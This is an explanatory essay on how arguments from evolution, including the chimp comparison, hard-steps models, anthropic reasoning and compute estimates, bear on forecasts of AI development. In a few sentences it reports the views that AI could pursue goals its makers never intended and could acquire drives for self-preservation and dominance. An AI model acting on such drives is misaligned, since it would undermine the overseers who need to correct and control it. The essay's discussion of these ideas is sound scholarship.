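# Evolutionary history as an argument about how AI will develop

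## Evolution, machine learning and arguments from analogy

People who try to foresee how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop often argue from the history of life, and a common comparison is between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, and their brains share a basic design, though the human brain is roughly three times larger. Yet humans have science and cities, and control where chimpanzees can live. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo finds it intuitively compelling to infer from this that AI will also become more capable very rapidly at some point. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding argues that the comparison is misleading, because humans went from having no language or cumulative technology to having both, and no later mind can repeat that step.

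The dispute continues. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told a radio interviewer in 2015 that machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us, and gave the example of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) asks which properties of the animal the speaker is assigning to the software, and how anyone established them. To judge such exchanges, a reader needs some biology, some machine learning and a clear idea of how much an analogy can prove.

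### Natural selection and genetic fitness

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace put forward natural selection in 1858 to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings without a designer. The biologist Richard Lewontin later reduced it to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes: individuals of a species differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Darwin used wolves as one example. Longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs. The cubs inherit their parents' long legs, and the trait spreads through the population over generations.

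A gene variant can spread through a population even if its advantage is small. Suppose a variant that lengthens wolves' legs makes up 1% of the copies of a gene, and each copy a wolf carries increases the number of cubs it can expect to raise by 5% of the number expected without the variant. In the simplest textbook model, the variant passes 50% after about 95 generations and 99% after fewer than 200. When many such changes build on earlier ones, a light-sensitive patch can become an eye. Nobody directs this process. A variant spreads because of its present effect on its bearers, so selection doesn't favour one that would help only after ten further changes. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, calls natural selection the "almost tautological observation that better replicators end up more common".

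Biologists measure this kind of success as fitness. A crude measure counts only an animal's own offspring. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton defined a broader one, inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the animal's effect on the offspring of its relatives, because relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. That effect counts more for closer relatives. An animal shares half of its genes with its child and a quarter with a full sibling's child, so a niece counts half as much as a daughter.

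That explains some behaviour which otherwise looks self-defeating. A ground squirrel that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself, but the neighbours who escape are often its kin. Under Hamilton's rule, such a trait spreads when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between the animals, *b* the number of extra offspring the helped animals have and *c* the number the helper forgoes. If a squirrel that calls has half a pup fewer on average, and the listeners are its full siblings (*r* = ½), calling spreads when it lets them raise more than one extra pup between them.

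Inclusive genetic fitness is a score that biologists compute. A squirrel only has to behave in ways that happened to score well in its ancestors' environment. It need not have any concept of the score or care about it.

### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, converts text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is gibberish.

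Training adjusts them automatically. A program feeds the network a passage, compares the probabilities with the word that really came next, and computes a measure of error, the loss. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. All these slopes together are the gradient. Each parameter then moves a little way downhill:

new value = old value − step size × slope

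Engineers call this procedure gradient descent, and they repeat it over an enormous amount of text. In later stages they usually use a different measure. The network attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that current AIs train on "synthetic challenges" and on imitating text that humans wrote.

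A trained network is distinct from the code that trains it. People write the training code and can read it, and it fixes the network's layout, the measure of success and the rule for updating. The trained network consists of the numbers, called parameters, that training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that machine-learning engineers specify an objective and a learning algorithm rather than program each parameter by hand. Someone who has read every line of the training code may therefore still have little idea how the finished network will answer a given question. Once training stops, what the network does depends on its parameters and its input, and the measure of success no longer operates.

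Like natural selection, gradient descent is a blind procedure that makes small changes and accumulates those that score well. But mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and selection acts afterwards on whole animals, whereas gradient descent computes a helpful direction for every parameter before it changes any of them. Some researchers do produce AI by simulated evolution. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes one such project, in which intelligent behaviour emerges in virtual environments without human data, and presents it as a deliberate departure from standard practice. Most arguments about AI, however, compare gradient descent with biological evolution.

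### Outer and inner processes

When a search produces something that itself learns or pursues goals, the search is the outer process and its product is the inner process. Evolution is an outer process that produced brains. On the most common reading, gradient descent is also an outer process, and the trained network is its inner process.

Hubinger and colleagues named a strict version of this pair the *base optimizer* and the *mesa-optimizer* (*mesa* is the Greek word they use for "below"). They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Most organisms, such as plants, just follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. Humans also plan, which lets them do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past,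 such as building computers. Outward behaviour does not settle whether a particular neural network plans in this sense, because that depends on its internal workings.

An animal's brain also learns during the animal's life. This within-lifetime learning is much faster than evolution, which gets one round of selection per generation, but its results do not enter the genes. When a chimpanzee learns to crack nuts, its offspring must still learn the skill themselves, by trial or by watching. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) illustrates what a fast inner process can do through an imagined argument about the newly arrived humans between two observers who have seen everything in the universe except intelligence. Believer expects brains and language to open an era in which many minds, building on one another's efforts, create the kind of complex things that took evolution hundreds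 of thousands of years. Skeptic takes Believer to mean that brains might have something like a 50% speed advantage.

There is a second way to match the parts of evolution to the parts of machine learning. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, answered a question from CuriousApe11 (2023), *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, by arguing that evolution mostly designs within-lifetime learning algorithms. On his view, it searches over the brain's architecture and what the brain finds rewarding, and learning does the rest. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think learning within a lifetime matters less. If Byrnes is right, evolution may correspond most naturally to researchers' search for better architectures and training methods, while training would correspond to the learning a brain does during its lifetime. Writers on AI do not always say which matching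 they have in mind, and the choice can change the conclusion.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that people expect such a period because AI can help build better AI, so each improvement shortens the wait for the next. An AI coding assistant might do 1% of the work of creating the next AI, a better one 5%, and a later one 50%. An AI that can do anything humans do could do all of it, while working faster than they do and in millions of copies.

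The speed of a takeoff is separate from whether it is smooth or sudden. It is smooth if anyone extrapolating from past progress would have predicted it, and sudden if ability jumps far above the earlier trend. A takeoff that lasted two years could still be smooth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a smooth takeoff, proposed an economic test for a "slow" one: world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so this is slow only compared with the even faster takeoffs some people expect, and Ngo notes that it is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

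### The form of an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy infers, from the fact that two things are alike in known respects, that they are alike in a further respect. The thing argued from is the source, usually the more familiar of the two, and the thing argued about is the target. When a teacher explains an electric circuit as a kind of plumbing, to take an example from Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, plumbing is the source. The bare form is this:

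- Source S has features A, and also feature P.
- Target T has features A.
- So T probably has P.

For example, suppose S is birds and T is a proposed flying machine. Birds are heavier than air, have wings and drive themselves forward (A), and they fly (P). The machine would also be heavier than air, have wings and drive itself forward, using an engine. So it would probably fly.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion, and the support the premises lend varies enormously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives both strong and weak examples. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, which works because the same mathematics governs both. Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 is much weaker. He observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes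 as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. Much depends on whether the known similarities are relevant to the inferred one, and philosophers have devised tests for that.

Arguments from evolution to AI also differ in what they set out to establish, and three strengths of conclusion are worth keeping apart.

An *existence proof* shows that something can happen. A single sparrow proves that an object heavier than air can fly. It also shows that a machine could fly, as long as flight does not require anything that only living tissue can supply.

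A *probability claim* holds that P is likely, perhaps by some date or at some cost. The sparrow is much weaker evidence for this kind of claim. Someone who said in 1890 that engineers would probably fly within twenty years needed to know about engines, their weight, and how many people were working on the problem.

A *claim about structure* holds that P will happen in a particular way. Many early designers expected machines to fly by flapping, as birds do, but the aeroplane that flew in 1903 had fixed wings and propellers. Wilbur Wright had, however, watched buzzards keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and he and his brother built a twisting wing into their machine. Birds were a poor guide to propulsion but a useful one to balance, so each structural likeness needs its own defence. A claim about structure can also be conditional. Someone may hold that machine intelligence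 will arrive suddenly *if* it arrives, without taking a view on whether it will.

A single comparison can be both an analogy and an existence proof. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison of training with evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

### What people infer about AI from evolution

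The most modest inference is that engineers can build intelligence, since an unguided process has already produced it. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat what evolution did. Others take the growth of the human brain since the split from chimpanzees as evidence about the speed of AI progress. A related argument starts from human culture, which grew explosively while human genes changed little. It holds that evolution built a much faster inner process, whose gains in ability vastly outstripped those that evolution had put into humans, and that training will do the same. Quintin Pope disputes this argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for the predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly generalize widely while its trained good behaviour does not. A dispute over how human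 culture took off underlies these arguments, and raises the question of whether one may argue by analogy from the origin of an ability when nobody knows what that origin was. Two further inferences concern what AI systems will want. The first starts from cases such as contraception, which humans use although evolution selected their ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses lessons from biological creatures to support the view that AI will steer toward something its makers never intended. The second comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who has argued that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, replies that evolution directed by intelligent people is closer to the domestication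 of animals.

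## The argument that engineers can build intelligence because evolution did

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer at Stanford University see, and concluded that it was up to a million times too slow. He still expected success, partly for a biological reason. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), his revision of a 1976 essay, compares AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before people managed it.

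Moravec treated evolution as more than an existence proof. He argued that natural selection and engineering work in essentially the same way. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines, and both have limited time and resources. He reasoned that we should not expect to find in nature a device that is too difficult for engineers to build, and that whatever nature does contain cannot be impossibly difficult to design. He thought machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade".

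John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted the argument that engineers can build intelligence because evolution did. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times more powerful. He also rejected the argument that AI should use neural networks because animals have them. His reason was that evolution can reach only some of the possible designs.

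Three decades later the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a more formal shape:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then humans can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He supports the second step by arguing that people have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to get there much faster. Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. He mentions in passing that evolution may have needed "an enormous amount of luck", an objection that became the centre of the debate.

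### The premise about engineers

Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took the argument apart. They distinguish two versions. One holds that engineers could rerun evolution on computers, and it depends on an estimate of computing power that Shulman and Bostrom found far out of reach. The other, the argument from problem difficulty, makes no assumption about method. It runs roughly as follows:

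1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

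Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 infers what thousands of researchers can do in a few decades from what blind selection can do with a whole planet over billions of years, and facts about evolution don't justify that inference. The inference depends on believing that engineers are good at finding shortcuts, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this belief must come from outside the evolutionary argument. But someone who trusts engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution has no need to ask how difficult intelligence was for evolution.

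In slides for the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives reasons for optimism and for caution. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilization. Engineers can use theory and planning instead of trying nearby variations at random, as evolution does. But they have less time and fewer resources than evolution, which had enormous populations and very many generations. Shulman concludes that a problem is at most as hard for engineers as it was for evolution, and that intelligent search may speed up progress on some problems more than others.

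Flight offers one test of how large the speed-up can be. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary sceptic who argues that engineers should not expect to achieve flight quickly, because evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. The sceptic's opponent forecasts that flight will arrive around the time engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and the historical data support that forecast. This is the kind of outside evidence that premise 3 requires, though it comes from a single technology.

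### Why every civilization finds that evolution succeeded

Premise 2 infers that intelligence can't be all that hard to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Shulman shows the flaw in this inference by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence here is good evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because nobody could have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve.

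Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the point with two scenarios. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life develops it. The observable universe contains far fewer than 10^1000 planets, but in a large enough universe intelligence would still evolve on a few. In both scenarios, intelligent beings who studied their planet's fossil record would find that evolution produced them. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to examine the evidence.

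The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, explains such effects with the example of a barn that is losing wheat. An investigator who wants to know whether mice or rats are to blame sets a mousetrap and catches a mouse. The trap could not have held a rat, so the catch is almost no evidence of which animal is to blame. In the same way, we cannot infer from the life on our own planet whether life is common, though we could if we found life on a second planet picked at random.

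This weakens the claim that a search for intelligence is likely to succeed, but not the existence proof. However lucky evolution was, human brains show that matter can be intelligent.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

How much the evolutionary argument is weakened depends on a dispute in probability theory about how to reason from the fact that one exists. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you know the set-up but not how the coin landed. You then see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

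Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Suppose this class is everyone God creates. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since you would exist either way. You then see that your room is one of the first ten. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 10 people in 1,000, or 1%, are if it landed tails. This observation is therefore a hundred times more likely on heads, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

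The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) also counts your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. So before you look at the door, tails is already a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, which brings you back to even odds.

| Rule | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
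|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

SSA uses proportions, and SIA also uses absolute numbers. Shulman makes SIA intuitive by imagining a radio show that flips a coin and calls one listener if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If you get a call, tails is more likely. The analogy is convincing only if existing is like getting a call. One difference is that listeners who aren't called can notice that they weren't, but people God never creates can't notice anything.

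The same reasoning applies to planets in place of rooms. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class finds that evolution succeeded on its planet, whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve. Our observation that it succeeded here is therefore not evidence either way, and premise 2 needs other support. Under SIA, someone who began with even odds should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it yields that many times more planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion, a follower of SIA should still be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

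The self-indication assumption (SIA) would suggest that intelligence evolves extremely easily, were it not for two observations. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence usually arose early, fewer planets would have produced it as late as ours did. We also see no aliens, and if civilizations were common, one might have colonized the Earth before humans evolved. Together these observations seem to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence appears fairly reliably but typically takes billions of years.

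Many people will distrust SIA because it settles a question of biology with almost no biological evidence. Stranger still, it requires anyone who gives even the slightest initial probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom leave the choice of rule open and look for evidence that would count under SSA too.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to SIA, but thought the doubts serious enough to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role". His main argument became brain emulation, the idea that engineers could simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. That argument doesn't depend on how likely evolution was to produce intelligence, because people can copy an existing design even if it took extreme luck to find.

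### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, so the selection effect does not explain away intelligence that appears on a separate branch of the tree of life. Biologists call the independent appearance of similar traits convergent evolution, and Moravec was already relying on it in the 1970s. He describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. The octopus probes the bowl, retreats to its lair and returns several times. Finally it wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork and pulls.

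The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago, and according to Shulman and Bostrom it was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses then evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently. The crow family split from our lineage about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from us about 100 million years ago, use tools and have a sense of number, and one review ranks them with the non-human great apes.

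Each case in which intelligence evolved independently rules out some ways in which it might have been hard to evolve. If getting from a worm's nerves to flexible learning and tool use had required an extremely unlikely event, it would be odd for that to have happened several times on one planet, including in lineages that led to no civilization. Shulman and Bostrom give this considerable weight because AI designers don't have to recreate cells, and the problems that matter to them probably arose after nervous systems did.

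But the evidence is weaker for the earliest and latest stages in the evolution of intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, and all these animals inherited them from their common ancestor. Even traits that evolved separately can depend on a shared inheritance. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of the ancestral neuron may have made later intelligence possible, and that feature may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

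No octopus or crow has reached human-level intelligence. Their brains may work in ways that do not scale up, much as early chess programs beat people at chess but were useless for anything else. Or there may be a further step between crow and human that is very hard. The absence of other civilizations on Earth is only weak evidence for such a step. Humans now occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user and have driven many species to extinction, so they may have prevented a second civilization from arising.

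### Carter's argument from the date

A second line of evidence concerns when humans appeared. Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a scientific civilization on a planet like ours if nothing cut it short. Nobody can calculate that from biology, and there is no reason to expect the answer to be close to the Sun's lifetime, since the processes that govern mutation are unrelated to those that govern how the Sun burns hydrogen. So Carter deliberately started without assuming any particular value. The average might be far shorter than the Sun's lifetime or far longer, and it would be about the same only by coincidence.

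Carter then compared the time evolution had taken on Earth, about 4 billion years, with the 10 billion years for which he expected the Sun to keep the planet habitable. If civilizations usually took 100 million years to evolve, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet, and Carter could think of no particular reason for the delay. If they usually take far longer than the Sun allows, our appearance after 4 billion years makes sense, because the rare planets that produce civilizations must do so while they are still habitable, and few will do so very early. Carter concluded that the average time is much longer than the Sun's lifetime, and that civilizations like ours are exceedingly rare.

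An example shows how much the initial assumptions affect the result. Suppose someone spreads their belief evenly over powers of ten, from a million years to 10^26 years. Times between one and ten billion years get 5% of the total, shorter times get 15% and longer times get 80%. If they then discard the shorter times, as Carter does, the longer times outweigh the middle band by sixteen to one. But the longer times had most of the weight before anyone considered evidence from the Earth, and they would have had much less if the range had stopped at 10^12 years.

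### Counting the hard steps

Carter also modelled how the long wait might break down. Civilization may require several innovations in sequence, some of them *hard steps*, whose expected waiting time is longer than the habitable life of the planet. Let there be *n* such steps, and let each have a small, constant chance per year of happening once the earlier ones are complete. Write those chances as λ₁ to λₙ. The probability that a planet has completed all of them by time *t* is then approximately

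λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

Almost no planets finish. Observers live only on those that do, so the useful figure is the probability of having finished by *t*, given that the planet finishes at some point within its habitable window *T*. To get it, divide the expression by the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. The λs and the *n*! cancel, which leaves

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

When only successes are observed, the time a hard step took doesn't show how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only from those who succeed. In a successful run, the two easy locks open quickly and the three hard ones each take something like a quarter or a third of an hour. If one of the hard locks instead needed a million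 years on average, its time in successful runs would look the same.

For that reason, a step that happened early was not necessarily easy. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the end of Earth's early bombardment, and Inference's *a lonely universe* recalls an argument from 2002 that the faster life arose here, the more probable it is elsewhere. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) rejects that argument as generally invalid, because the early date may reflect a selection effect rather than the rate at which life arises. If seven hard steps all occurred within 5.5 billion years, the first would come after about 0.7 billion years on average, however improbable it was.

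The dates do constrain how many hard steps there were. Current estimates leave the Earth about 1.1 billion habitable years, much less than Carter assumed. If the whole window is 5.5 billion years, humans arrived after 4.4 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least that early is

(4.4/5.5)⁷ = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

This is the 21% that Hanson calculated. With one hard step the figure is 80%, with twenty about 1%, and with a hundred about two in ten billion. So selection effects cannot have sped up human evolution at hundreds of separate points. They are also unlikely to have done so twice in recent times. If the last of seven hard steps came with humans, the chance that another fell within the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is below 1%.

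Shulman and Bostrom count this in favour of the evolutionary argument, and it does rule out some pessimistic possibilities. But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one is. A single step between apes and humans, with odds of 1 in 10^1000, would still fit the dates. Carter's two candidates for hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", and the second would be the worst place for a hard step from an AI designer's point of view.

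The count also assumes that steps are permanent. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend the model to include catastrophes that undo a step. The successful planets then tend to be those that completed the fragile steps quickly, before a catastrophe, so the simple formula may underestimate how many steps there were. Shulman and Bostrom had noticed this problem but thought it modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

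### The reassessment by Mills and colleagues

Most of the people who developed the hard-steps model were physicists, economists and futurists. In a reply to them, Mills, Macalady and colleagues, who study how life and the Earth changed together, propose that there may have been no hard steps. The reply appeared in 2024 as a preprint titled *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, and *Science Advances* published it in 2025.

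They dispute Carter's reason for dismissing easy evolution, which was that nothing obvious could have delayed us. They argue that for much of Earth's history its surface may have been unfit for complex cells and animals as well as for humans, for instance because the air held too little oxygen. Humans would then have appeared late because the conditions they needed arose late, and evolution might have moved fairly quickly once those conditions existed.

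Mills and colleagues also question whether a step that happened only once must be improbable. The steps most often proposed as improbable are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, but there are other possible explanations. The first organisms to evolve a trait may fill the niche and prevent others from evolving it later, or may change the environment so that the step can't happen again. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. A trait may also have evolved several times, with only one lineage surviving.

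They illustrate that last possibility with an amoeba. Biologists used to think that only once had complex cells captured a photosynthetic bacterium and made it a permanent part of themselves, over a billion years ago in the ancestors of algae and plants. They later recognized that the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* had done much the same about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, no one today would suspect that the event had happened twice. Human intelligence may be a similar case, since Neanderthals existed until fairly recently and our ancestors may have helped eliminate them.

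Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and Hanson thinks they have not answered the best evidence for it. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, he grants that each transition could have waited for the right environment. But he argues that it would then be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between transitions to be roughly equal to one another and to the time the Earth has left. He also asks why we see no other civilizations. If no step up to the human level is improbable, he argues, then some later step between our level and that of a civilization visible across space must be very improbable.

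The even spacing is weak support for Hanson because the gaps are more regular than we would expect from the model. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between the five candidates at 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Five hard steps falling at random in 5.5 billion years would have gaps of about the same average length, but with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion. The match with the time remaining is better evidence for Hanson, but it is a single number.

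Other researchers also think evolution faced a hard step, but they place it elsewhere. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the two main thresholds were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. For example, genes specify the molecular machinery that reads genes, so the two had to emerge together. They support this conjecture with a game-theoretic model. If it is right about language, crows and octopuses are poor evidence for premise 2, because neither developed symbolic language.

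### What the AI systems of 2026 confirm

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI. By late 2026 engineers had built systems that write software, prove new mathematical theorems and work for long stretches without help. Shulman and Bostrom define human-level AI as AI that matches people in virtually every domain. These systems do not yet do that, but they have covered much of the distance. Instead of rerunning evolution, engineers used gradient descent to train networks whose layout people had chosen, largely on text that people had written.

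The conclusion of the evolutionary argument looks right, but this gives only limited support to its premises, since a forecast can come true for reasons other than the ones its author gave. Engineers have built supersonic aircraft, which evolution never did, and perhaps intelligence is another problem that suits engineers better than natural selection. Machine learning's record of success now provides the outside evidence that Shulman and Bostrom said premise 3 needed. But anyone who has that record can forecast from it directly and has much less use for the premise.

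The new evidence is more interesting for premise 2, because it isn't subject to a selection effect. We could easily have lived on a planet where AI research failed, so the success of AI, like the presence of sonar, is ordinary evidence against Hard Intelligence. Under that hypothesis, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, yet gradient descent starts from random numbers and, through small improvements, reproduces much of what human intelligence does. It does so with artificial neurons far simpler than real ones, which makes it less likely that the ancestral neuron had some indispensable feature.

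There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Gradient descent computes its direction in advance and natural selection does not, so one may be able to follow a path that the other cannot. The bigger problem is that the training text exists because a species with language had already evolved, so a network that learns from it starts past the threshold that Prokopenko and colleagues think was so hard to cross. Projects that evolve agents in virtual worlds without human data would test premise 2 more directly, if they reached comparable ability.

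## Estimates of the computing power needed to repeat evolution

If engineers could simulate evolution on a computer, they could produce intelligence without understanding how it works. Few people propose doing this, but forecasters use the computation it would require as an upper bound. If simulating all the neural activity in evolutionary history would yield a human-level mind, then building one cannot require more computation than that, and a cleverer method would require less. The bound holds only if the simulation includes everything that mattered and evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck.

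Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, while the computation needed for a whole simulation or training run is a total number of operations. Because these numbers are so large and uncertain, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

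### Ten trillion trillion neurons

Engineers don't have to recreate cells, whose chemistry may have accounted for much of evolution, so Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 estimate starts with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. It counts neurons rather than animals because most of the computation in artificial evolution goes into testing candidates, and testing a brain means running it.

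1. *Neurons alive at any one time.* There are about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, the total would be 10^24. This is generous, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans barely affect the total: before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with under 10^18 neurons between them.
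2. *Cost per neuron.* A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models add three or four orders of magnitude to the realistic figure, for a maximum of about 10^10. Models that lump neurons together subtract two or three from the simple figure, for a minimum of about 1.
3. *Speed.* To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation must run 10^9 times faster than life.

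Multiplying these gives the required computer speed, in operations per second:

- low end: 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34
- high end: 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The high end is right, but the low end is a thousand times smaller than their inputs imply. Subtracting three orders of magnitude from a computing requirement of 1 instead of 1,000 would produce this error.

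The mistake weakens their own conclusion that even a century of progress at the rate they assumed would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and they assumed that computers would improve tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which is just enough to reach 10^31. With the corrected figure, their conclusion holds, because reaching the low end would take about 120 years and reaching the high end almost 190.

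### How much engineers could save

A faithful simulation of evolution would waste most of its computation, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and mature more slowly, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection came from contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a design that no small change improves. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, for instance by giving the simulated animals gradually harder intelligence tests.

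Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the savings, and wrote that they "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the corrected low end to 10^9 operations per second, which is less than a phone can do. Savings of 5 would reduce the high end to 10^39, which at their assumed rate of progress was more than 150 years away. So wide a range gives very little indication of when engineers could evolve a mind, and Shulman and Bostrom fell back on the more general argument about how difficult the problem is. The upper bound still holds despite this uncertainty, because savings can only reduce the computing power needed.

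### Cotra's evolution anchor

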